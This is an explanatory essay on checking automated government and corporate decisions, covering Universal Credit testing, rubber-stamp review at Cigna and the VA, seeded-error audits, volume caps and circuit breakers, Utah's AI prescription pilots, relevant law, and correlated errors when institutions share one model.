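### The Universal Credit test

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions checks claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, through a programme called Targeted Case Review. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the department did not use algorithmic risk scoring to choose cases for review, as Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records. By November 2026 the department had begun a limited live test of a model for choosing them.

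The department already used a machine learning model to flag risky requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. It told Parliament that the model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk advances (*Social Security Benefits*, Parallel Parliament). It also published an assessment of the model's fairness. Using a control group is a strength, because neither Robodebt's pilot nor HMRC's seems to have had one. But a model can beat a control group and still flag mostly innocent people. If 10% of requests picked at random were improper (an invented figure) and 30% of those picked by the model were, 70% of the requests it flagged would still come from people who had done nothing wrong.

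Keeping the new test small limits the harm while the department learns, but it does not ensure that the results will hold in wider use. For that, the reviewers need the same experience and time per case as the people who would do the work later. If the department eventually wants to review claims with lower risk scores, the test has to include some of them. It should also mix in randomly chosen claims without telling reviewers which are which, because a reviewer who knows that a model flagged a claim may search it harder and find more.

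The department would then need to count how many people with correct claims it asked for documents, and how many of them lost money while looking for the documents. It should set a limit on both numbers before the test starts, and expand only after it has appeal results or has re-examined a sample of the decisions. It should also keep a separate count of people who do not reply. HMRC's pilot included them in the same total as people who had left the country.

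## Can human reviewers check decisions made at machine speed?

HMRC's restarted Child Benefit programme was small enough for a separate team to check every case. Checking every case is much harder at Robodebt's scale. If a system makes 20,000 decisions a week and a proper review takes 30 minutes, reviewing them all takes 10,000 hours a week, the work of about 290 people on 35-hour weeks. Ten reviewers working the same hours would have about one minute per case.

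In one minute, a reviewer can check that a sum adds up or that a form is in the file, but she can't ring an employer and wait for payslips. An agency that automated to save on staff is unlikely to hire 290 reviewers, so it has to either review a few cases properly or glance at all of them, which lets it say that a person approved every decision.

### Why reviewers agree with the computer

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine a case less closely than one would without it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes two forms: omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which they follow the system's advice despite evidence against it, such as by approving a debt that payslips in the file contradict. Experts make these errors too, and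 training reduces the bias without removing it.

Nominal approval, or rubber-stamping, means signing off on a decision without examining it. A reviewer with a quota and one minute per case may know that she isn't checking anything. More time would let her check each case properly, but it would not necessarily eliminate automation bias.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used software that collects a veteran's blood pressure readings into a summary sheet, which an employee reviews before setting a disability rating. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found that ratings were still wrong in 27% of these claims. The figure doesn't show how many other mistakes the employees caught, or how accurate their ratings would have been without the software. Jason Anderson, a former VA claims rater, told the news site The War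 Horse that the department's automated tool sped up his work but he often had to find what it had missed.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by computer, but an agency can get around this by having someone click "approve". Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, but Green cites evidence that people are bad at telling which outputs are wrong. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. The other seven documents call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

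Green argues that such rules can do harm. An agency can adopt a tool it doesn't trust because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes, then blame that person for missing them. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm suits the task and that people can actually oversee it, and then to get public approval before using it. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides to be safe, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

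A recent proposal has the weakness he describes. The Santander protocol by Rodríguez Arias and colleagues warns a firm when it has automated at least 80% of the working time in a process. But the protocol cancels the warning if regulation requires human involvement at any step, whether or not the person catches any errors. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge research showing that formal oversight does not guarantee real control.

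However, much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can verify when the decision is made. A reviewer of benefit debts who has time to ask an employer whether someone was working in March should do better than a judge with a risk score. Green also mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the computer's can also help. His evidence is a good reason not to assume that a human reviewer makes a system safe, but it doesn't show that reviewers always fail.

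### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna removed the human bottleneck while keeping a doctor in the process. Former executives told the news organisation ProPublica, which published its investigation in March 2023, that denying a claim on medical grounds used to cost a few hundred dollars because a nurse and then a doctor looked at it. Paying for a cheap test therefore cost less than denying the claim.

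In Cigna's PxDx process (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), software compares the code for a treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that treatment necessary, and sends mismatches to the company's doctors. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas half-hour reviews would have taken 150,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 took ten seconds.

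Cigna once paid every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Before adding the test to the list, officials estimated they would deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would likely have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified.

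Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that PxDx is simple code-matching software that covers about 50 low-cost procedures and is used to deny less than 1% of all claims. It said the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for the refused amount. These points concern how much harm the denials did, not whether anyone checked them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

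Nobody has established how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. The executive who developed the process said it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. But even on Cigna's account, the doctors appear to have looked mainly at the information the software had compared. A mistake is most likely where the list doesn't fit a particular patient, and a reviewer usually needs the patient's file to find it.

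Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in March 2025 (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The health plans required a medical director to decide what was necessary. Drozd rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found the remaining claims plausible but did not decide whether the patients' account was true. He dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits.

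By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that the plaintiffs file their argument for a class action by October 29 and gives a trial date of November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

Doctors can also rubber-stamp a person's recommendation. A former Cigna medical director said colleagues kept pace by pasting in denial wording a nurse had prepared, a habit known inside the company as "click and close". PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, republished her account along with Cigna's response that it does not allow rubber-stamping.

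### What a 2% override rate can mean

The VA's disability ratings raise a different problem, because the reviewers' low override rate can be read in two ways. Staff overrode about 2% of 1.4 million automated assessments, or roughly 28,000. Charette takes this as a sign that people hesitate to question a computer. Krause, in *WSJ Says New VA Disability Calculators Too Veteran Friendly*, welcomes the faster system and thinks the 2% shows that few ratings were exaggerated.

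Krause quotes the Wall Street Journal's 2015 report on the software. Mark Adams, a VA rater, picked a mental health case and entered only the symptoms the veteran had reported. The program gave a 70% disability rating. He then spent an hour adding five pieces of evidence from the file, including treatment records that did not support such severe symptoms, and got 70% again. He thought a human rater would have given 30%. This was one case and one man's estimate, but it suggests that the program's rating did not reflect the evidence a rater would use to dispute it. Greenspun (2015) quotes a VA psychologist from the same report, who said that examiners had to tick every symptom a veteran described, whatever they observed.

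Raters also had a reason not to override the system. It reported each override to the VA's central office, and one rater who overrode a 70% rating was marked as having made an error. VA officials said they tracked overrides to find defects and training needs.

The override rate combines three unknowns:

override rate = (share wrong × share of those caught) + (share right × share of those overridden by mistake)

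Very different offices can therefore have the same rate. In this invented example, each one overrides 400 of its 20,000 decisions a week:

| Office | Wrong decisions | Wrong ones caught | Right ones overridden | Wrong ones let through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 4,000 | 400 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Poor system, reviewers who override at random | 4,000 | 80 | 320 | 3,920 |

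Requiring more overrides would not solve this, since reviewers could meet a quota by overriding at random.

Checking overrides helps only in part. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined a sample of 244 from the roughly 50,800 overrides that staff made in the VA's current rating software during six months of 2024. It estimated that about 5,200 of all the overrides, or one in ten, were unwarranted because the software's warning was right. But a sample of overrides excludes cases in which staff wrongly accepted the software's answer, which is where automation bias would appear.

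Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a good override. The inspectors sampled 24 overrides of the tool that calculates disability percentages and found all of them warranted, but the VA's own check found only about 64% accurate. If 64% of such overrides were right, the chance that all 24 in a sample would be right is about one in 45,000, so the two checks probably used different standards or different cases. The VA had dropped routine reviews of overrides in 2019, partly because most had turned out to be correct. One office had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review.

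### Seeding known errors

An agency can tell the three invented offices apart by seeding the queue with cases whose correct outcome it already knows. It doesn't tell reviewers which cases these are. Suppose it adds 100 wrong decisions and 100 right ones. Reviewers in the first office would reject all 100 wrong decisions, those in the second about 10, and those in the third about 2.

The results also give an estimate of how many real decisions are wrong. If reviewers reject a share *d* of the seeded wrong decisions and a share *f* of the seeded right ones, and override a share *r* of the real cases, then

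share wrong = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

For the second office, this is 2% ÷ 10%, or 20%. Because the test included only 100 wrong decisions, the true figure could be between about 13% and 50%, but even 13% is far more than the 2% override rate suggests. For the third office, *d* and *f* are equal, so the formula gives no answer. Its reviewers can't tell right decisions from wrong ones, so their overrides carry no information.

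The seeded errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or reviewers will seem more careful than they are and the system more accurate than it is. An agency also can't seed a mistake it doesn't recognise, and Robodebt's managers probably wouldn't have recognised income averaging as one. Old cases that a tribunal or a full investigation has overturned are a better source, with each file restored to how it looked when the agency first decided. Someone must also remove the seeded cases before the system sends anyone a bill.

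### When review works

To catch the software's errors, reviewers need evidence that the software did not use. Michigan's investigators let many false fraud findings through because they applied the same wage-spreading rule as the computer. Task & Purpose (2025) reports that inspectors found "overreliance" at the VA on a payment calculator that gave wrong results in test scenarios.

Reviewers also have to check the right things. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 benefit awards to survivors, which software could make without human involvement. Most of the awards seemed justified, but nearly all the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. At least 2% led to improper payments. The VA's checklist for automated claims mainly covered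 whether the software had read the data correctly and followed its rules, so a reviewer could complete it without noticing that the rules produced defective letters.

Adding a stage of review does not always reduce errors, even when people make the original decisions. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, studied a quality review programme for veterans' appeals and told Medical Xpress (2019) that it had "none of its intended effects to reduce errors".

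If a system makes 20,000 decisions a week, ten reviewers who spend 30 minutes on each case can check 700 of them, or 3.5%. Suppose 20% of the decisions are wrong. If the reviewers choose cases at random, they will find about 140 of the 4,000 errors and can estimate the overall error rate to within about three percentage points. If they choose cases by risk, and half of those cases are wrong, they will find 350 errors. Choosing by risk helps more people directly, but it doesn't show how common errors are among the decisions nobody reviewed, so an agency needs to use both methods.

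Either way, more than 3,600 wrong decisions go out that week unless the reviewers can stop the whole batch. Holding back one week's decisions until someone fixes the fault would prevent 4,000 errors. Ten reviewers doing random checks would correct fewer than that in half a year.

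## Which limits stop a faulty system before it harms thousands?

Reviewers who correct decisions one at a time cannot keep up with a system that makes 20,000 a week. To contain an error that repeats across many decisions, an agency has to limit the system itself, and three limits work well together. A sampled audit measures how many decisions are wrong. A circuit breaker, a rule set in advance, halts the system automatically if the audit result or another warning measure passes a threshold. A cap on how many decisions the system may make in a given period limits the damage before the audit results come in.

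### Setting the cap

Before launch, an agency can decide how many wrong decisions it could tolerate and put right, then rearrange the earlier formula for wrong decisions to find the weekly volume:

cap = tolerable wrong decisions ÷ (worst plausible share wrong × weeks to detection)

Suppose an agency could tolerate 200 wrong decisions, up to 40% of its decisions might be wrong, and it would need 10 weeks to find out and stop. It could then make at most 200 ÷ (0.4 × 10) = 50 decisions a week. HMRC restarted its Child Benefit checks at that rate.

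All three inputs are judgements. An agency might accept 200 mistaken letters that people can answer by phone, but not 200 mistaken seizures of wages. Michigan later reversed 85% of its computer-only fraud findings, so the worst plausible share of errors can be far above 40%. At 85%, the cap falls to 23 a week.

Agencies are probably most optimistic about how quickly they will detect an error. Robodebt ran for about 165 weeks after its national launch. At 50 decisions a week, it would have made about 8,250 decisions in that time. If 40% were wrong, that would be 3,300 errors, many more than 200, but the real system sent nearly 8,250 debt notices in a single week.

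A cap on the running total of decisions protects people better when nobody knows how long it will take to detect an error. In the example, the agency could pause after 500 decisions until an audit had cleared them. If the error rate is at most 40%, no more than about 200 people would get a wrong decision, however long the audit took.

### How an audit allows a higher cap

Suppose auditors fully re-examine a random sample of 20 of each week's decisions during the following week, and the system halts if four or more are wrong. If 40% of all decisions are wrong, the first sample has a 98% chance of triggering the halt. The system will then have run for two weeks instead of ten, so the cap can rise to 200 ÷ (0.4 × 2), or 250 decisions a week. At half an hour per file, the audit takes ten hours a week and lets the agency make five times as many decisions. If the auditors need three weeks to get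 payslips from employers, detection takes four weeks and the cap falls to 125.

This calculation assumes that the largest error does the most damage. But auditors take longer to detect a smaller one, as these figures for a system making 250 decisions a week show:

| True share wrong | Chance that one week's audit triggers a halt | Average weeks of decisions before the halt | Average wrong decisions |
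| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 98% | 2.0 | about 200 |
| 20% | 59% | 2.7 | about 135 |
| 10% | 13% | 8.5 | about 215 |
| 5% | 1.6% | 64 | about 800 |

An error that affects 10% of decisions harms slightly more people than one that affects 40%, because it goes unnoticed for longer. To catch some of these less frequent errors, the agency could add a second test. Every ten weeks, it would count the wrong decisions in the last 200 audited files and halt the system if there were 17 or more. This test would catch a 10% error about four times in five. If 5% of all decisions were wrong, it would halt the system needlessly about 2% of the time.

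### What a circuit breaker has to specify

A rule such as "stop if the error rate becomes too high" leaves officials to argue about its meaning while the system is still running. A complete rule for the same invented agency could look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Measure | Wrong decisions among those drawn at random, including cases in which the person never replied |
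| Threshold | Four or more |
| Minimum sample | 20 finished reviews a week |
| Halt | The software stops new decisions and all recovery without waiting for an official to approve |
| Restart | Only the head of audit may restart the system, at a fifth of the old cap, after publishing the cause |
| Decisions already made | The agency freezes every decision made under the same rule, re-examines it and repays people without making them apply |

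Without a minimum sample, the system could halt because of a single mistake in two audited files, which is an error rate of 50%. The system should also halt if auditors finish fewer than 20 files, because otherwise a manager could disable the circuit breaker by taking staff away from the audit.

Someone with no savings target to meet should have the power to restart the system. A lower cap after the restart limits the harm if the repair failed.

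For a faster check, an agency can pause the system temporarily when its findings exceed a set number. When Michigan's fraud findings jumped fivefold in 2014, a limit of twice the usual monthly number would have triggered a pause within about two weeks, assuming the cases arrived evenly. Auditors could then have checked whether the extra findings were sound.

### Delaying actions that are hard to undo

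With delayed effect, an agency tells a person about its decision, then waits before it takes money or stops a payment. The wait matters because a refund does not restore a home someone lost while the agency was holding her money. If a circuit breaker halts the system during the wait, the agency cancels the pending decisions before they take effect.

The delay shortens the period in which wrong decisions can take effect:

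weeks of harmful decisions = weeks to detection − weeks of delay

If an error takes ten weeks to detect and each decision takes effect after an eight-week delay, only two weeks' decisions take effect before the halt. The cap can then be 250 decisions a week, the same as with the weekly audit. If the delay is at least as long as detection takes, nobody loses money to the error.

Delaying a decision's effect only helps if someone checks the decision during the delay. Michigan's agency sent Grant Bauserman its fraud notices more than six months before it took his tax refund, but nobody checked during that time whether the notices were right. A delay also protects people who never learn of a decision, whereas the pause in recovery recommended by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would cover only debts that someone is reviewing or disputing.

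If the agency is still paying someone and delays a correct suspension by eight weeks, it makes eight more weeks of payments that it may never recover. A shorter delay and a faster audit make more sense in these cases.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial firms had to work out such limits earlier than welfare agencies because their systems can lose money by the second. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, explains the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

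Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In 2012, Knight reused the function's on-switch in new software, but a technician copied that software to only seven of the eight servers. On the eighth, the switch activated the old function, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

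Knight had several things that looked like safeguards:

- It installed the software in stages from July 27. But the exchange programme that would use it did not begin until August 1, so the earlier stages could not show how the servers would handle its orders.
- An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened. Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
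- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.

Knight's senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The firm stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause.

Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold. If these built up evenly in that one account, they passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000 by then. Orders already on their way would have added to that, but an automatic stop could still have prevented nearly all of the final loss.

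Stock exchanges have automatic stops for the whole market. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except near the end of the day. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. The measure, the threshold and the restart are all set in advance. These stops halted trading four times in March 2020. But a fall in the index would have been the wrong measure for Knight's error, because Knight was buying some shares and selling others. Knight needed a check on its own output, and the SEC faulted it for not comparing the orders leaving the software with those entering it.

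### CrowdStrike and release in stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that made more than 8 million Windows machines restart over and over, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update required the software to examine 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. The computer crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. The checking program missed the problem because it was also written to expect 21. Earlier updates had worked because none required a particular value for the 21st piece.

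TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that the company relied partly on those earlier successes when it released the update. They were poor evidence because none of them had tested the faulty part. A benefits agency could make the same mistake by testing its software only on people with steady wages, for whom income averaging works.

Afterwards CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages. Each update goes first to a small test group, called a canary, and if it works there, to successively larger groups. The company waits after each step to check the machines, and reverses the update if they fail. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the number of people or systems a fault can reach before someone contains it. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty update to 1% of the machines it crashed, and waited, the blast radius would have been about 80,000 machines instead of 8 million.

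Staging works well for faults that crash computers, because a crash is obvious within minutes. A false debt looks like a real one until someone examines the file, so a benefits agency has to wait for an audit at each stage. The agency also has more reason to stage its decisions, because its errors can take longer to undo. Roughly 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online in about ten days, while Australia took years to repay the people it had charged with false debts.

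### Utah's AI prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot that combines most of these limits. An AI system from the company Nolla Health diagnoses mild to moderate acne from photographs and a questionnaire, then prescribes a treatment for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives the starting price as $4.99 a month. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the stages:

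| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

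To advance, the system needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The patient numbers in the first two stages cap the running total.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes a circuit breaker. The company must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The system can then no longer prescribe alone, and physicians go back to checking every case. Patients can still get treatment during a halt, though they may wait longer. The system must also block or refer certain patients, including anyone who is pregnant or under 18, and it cannot prescribe pills.

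The 95% test is reasonably strict. If physicians would agree with only 90% of the prescriptions, a sample of 100 would pass about 6% of the time. The requirement for no serious adverse events is weaker, because 100 patients without one are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. After 600 patients without one, the rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or 50 serious events among 10,000 patients. Utah's main protection against rare harm is therefore its choice of a mild condition and low-risk creams.

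The third stage has two weaknesses. Checking 10% of cases a month requires five reviews for 50 prescriptions and 2,000 for 20,000, which is far more than the agency needs to detect a common error. A minimum number of reviews would work better. A monthly check also lets an error continue for several weeks, and the published stages include no weekly cap for that period.

An earlier Utah pilot, which lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions, shows why the choice of cases matters. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals beforehand, the next 1,000 patients' afterwards, and then 5–10% each month. The list covers up to about 200 drugs, so 250 renewals might include only one or two of each. The office has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines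 needs its own 250 before it can advance. An error that affects only heart drugs is much more likely to appear in 250 heart prescriptions than in 250 mixed ones.

### Delay, false alarms and overrides

The most direct objection to a cap is that it makes eligible people wait. A cap of 50 approvals a week, for example, would leave applicants without money they need. An agency can avoid much of the delay by capping only the decisions that hurt people, such as refusals, debts and suspensions. Wrong approvals cost public money, so approvals may need a limit too, but a looser one. During a halt, staff can handle urgent cases, as Utah's physicians would.

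False alarms are unavoidable. In the invented agency, a system with a 5% error rate, which the agency considers normal, has a 1.6% chance of a needless halt each week and about a 56% chance over a year. Raising the threshold from four wrong files to five would reduce false halts to one in about seven years, but it would also lower the chance of catching a 20% error rate in any one week from 59% to 37%. A pause of a week or two usually does less harm than a long-running error, so the lower threshold seems better for debts and suspensions.

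A threshold can still be too sensitive. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for the day after a 7% fall. The rule halted trading twice in the first four trading days, and regulators then dropped it. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the halt took effect. Benefit claimants cannot trigger a halt that way, but officials would probably abandon one just as quickly if it stopped their system every week.

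False alarms in Utah's prescription renewal pilot have been milder. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians considered 69% of the system's referrals to them appropriate. The other 31% took up doctors' time but did not put patients at risk.

The same pilot shows that an agency has to define its measure exactly. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in its first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. ICT&health reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases. Only the second figure would meet the acne pilot's 95% rule. An agency that chooses between the two after seeing both can pick the one that lets the pilot continue.

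Even if everything works, errors below the circuit breaker's threshold remain. At 250 decisions a week, a 5% error rate means about 650 wrong decisions a year, and those people still need a hearing and an appeal. The circuit breaker would also never trip if auditors accepted a faulty rule, such as income averaging. The cap would still apply, because it does not depend on anyone recognising the error.

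Officials can also override a halt or refuse to order one. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes how Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the renewal pilot in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The pilot continued. The board has no power to end it, though the state's AI office can do so at any time for any reason. The office also has a legal duty to foster innovation, which gives it a reason to keep a pilot going. Its decision may still have been right, and no serious safety incident had come to light, but a restart rule is more credible if whoever applies it has no interest in the programme's success.

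Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects to the stages themselves in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Continuous review is better if physicians have time to do it properly. If they have only a few seconds per case, careful checks of fewer, randomly chosen cases are better because they reveal more, as long as a bad result stops the system.

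A system's design cannot stop a minister who is determined to continue, but it can make the override visible, for example by requiring the minister to sign and publish the reasons. Robodebt had no such rule, so Karen Harfield's superior could dismiss her warning in private.

### What the law requires

Some of the firmest legal limits on automated decisions apply to share trading. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits, and each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The rule was already in force when Knight made its faulty trades, so requiring controls by law does not guarantee that they will work.

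Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a government policy, not a statute, binds most federal departments. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it, test it, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge decisions. A person must make the final decision at the two highest of the directive's four impact levels. The directive covers software with fixed rules, so it would apply to a scheme like Robodebt. It does not require a cap on volume or an automatic halt.

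The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. People overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it, and an authority that has reason to think it poses a risk must suspend it. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The Act relies on people to notice the problem and stop the system, as Knight did. It also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably doesn't cover systems like Robodebt and MiDAS.

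In November 2023, the Australian government promised to develop a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It promised to follow principles from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which called for a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the system works, and published rules that outside experts can examine. The Commission also asked the government to consider a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could run the sampled audits, but none of these recommendations includes a cap or a circuit breaker. A separate change to the Privacy Act, due to take effect on December 10, 2026, requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in significant automated decisions.

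The dispute has since moved to the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled Australians' support. Weisenberger (2026), in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, argues that letting an algorithm control this care and removing people from the process will damage lives. The government believes that automation in general saves time and money. Delaying the effect of automated decisions would matter a great deal here, because a later payment can't supply the care a person missed. If a new plan cut someone's support, the agency could keep funding the old plan until a person had checked the change.

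## Do institutions that share an AI model share its mistakes?

Robodebt's error, spreading people's wages over months when they were out of work, was confined to one department. A woman with a false Centrelink debt could still apply to a bank or an insurer, and neither had any reason to make the same error. But if the agency, the bank and the insurer all used the same AI model to assess her, and that model misread irregular work histories, she could face the same mistake at all three.

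### Monoculture and homogenisation

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin every field if all the farmers plant the same crop. They show that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock like that disease, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

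In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or buy a ranking from an algorithm available to both. As an invented example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 1 to any employer, and the only possible mistake is to rank the best one last. Each recruiter makes this mistake 20% of the time, independently of the other, and the algorithm makes it 10% of the time.

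Both firms miss the best candidate 10% of the time if they use the algorithm, but only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if they use recruiters, because the second firm assesses her independently after the first passes her over. The two hires are worth 11.64 together on average with recruiters and 11.1 with the algorithm. Yet each firm does better by buying the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both buy it.

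*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures outcome homogenisation, the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. It divides the share of people who get a bad result from every decision-maker by the share expected if each decision-maker's bad results were independent of the others'. A ratio above 1 means that bad results fall on the same people more often than the error rates alone would produce.

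Suppose 100,000 eligible people each apply to five institutions, and each institution wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the mistakes are independent, on average only one person is rejected by all five (0.1⁵ is one in 100,000). If the institutions share one model and give it the same inputs, all five reject the same 10,000 people, and the homogenisation measure is 10,000.

There are 50,000 wrong rejections whether or not the institutions share a model. If their mistakes are independent, about 41,000 people get at least one wrong rejection, but all except one of them are accepted somewhere else. If they share a model, 10,000 people get five wrong rejections each and are accepted nowhere.

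Real overlap falls between these extremes. If the errors of any two institutions have a correlation of ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), both reject this share of the applicants:

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

The number rejected by all five depends on more than ρ. The figures below use the beta-binomial distribution, a common way to model errors that cluster on the same people:

| Errors at the five institutions | Wrongly rejected by all five, per 100,000 |
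| --- | --- |
| Independent | 1 |
| Correlation of 0.26 | about 550 |
| Correlation of 0.36 | about 1,200 |
| Identical | 10,000 |

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured the two middle correlations in a study of the internal activity of 15 language models judging true and false claims. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Even a correlation of 0.26 would leave hundreds of times as many people with no institution to turn to as independent errors would.

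### Jobs, loans and debts

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), the main reply to this worry, was co-written by one of the people who first raised it. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If they do share one, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice once the first firm has hired its favourite. A shared algorithm changes who is left out, but it leaves out more people only if every firm hires whoever scores above a fixed threshold. Hedden and Raghavan think this is the wrong model of a job market, because it implies that using different algorithms would create more jobs.

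It describes a benefits agency fairly well, though. A claimant doesn't become eligible for unemployment benefit because a better-qualified one has gone elsewhere, and Michigan could accuse any number of people of fraud. Insurance claims work similarly. Lending is somewhere in between, since a bank has limited money but usually also a minimum standard. The reply is therefore strong for hiring and much weaker for the decisions that went wrong in Australia and Michigan.

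Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated both situations with real résumés and job descriptions. In the first, each of 20 firms interviewed the applicants it ranked in the top quarter. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a varied set of language models, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of the excluded applicants may have suited none of the jobs, so not every exclusion was necessarily a mistake.

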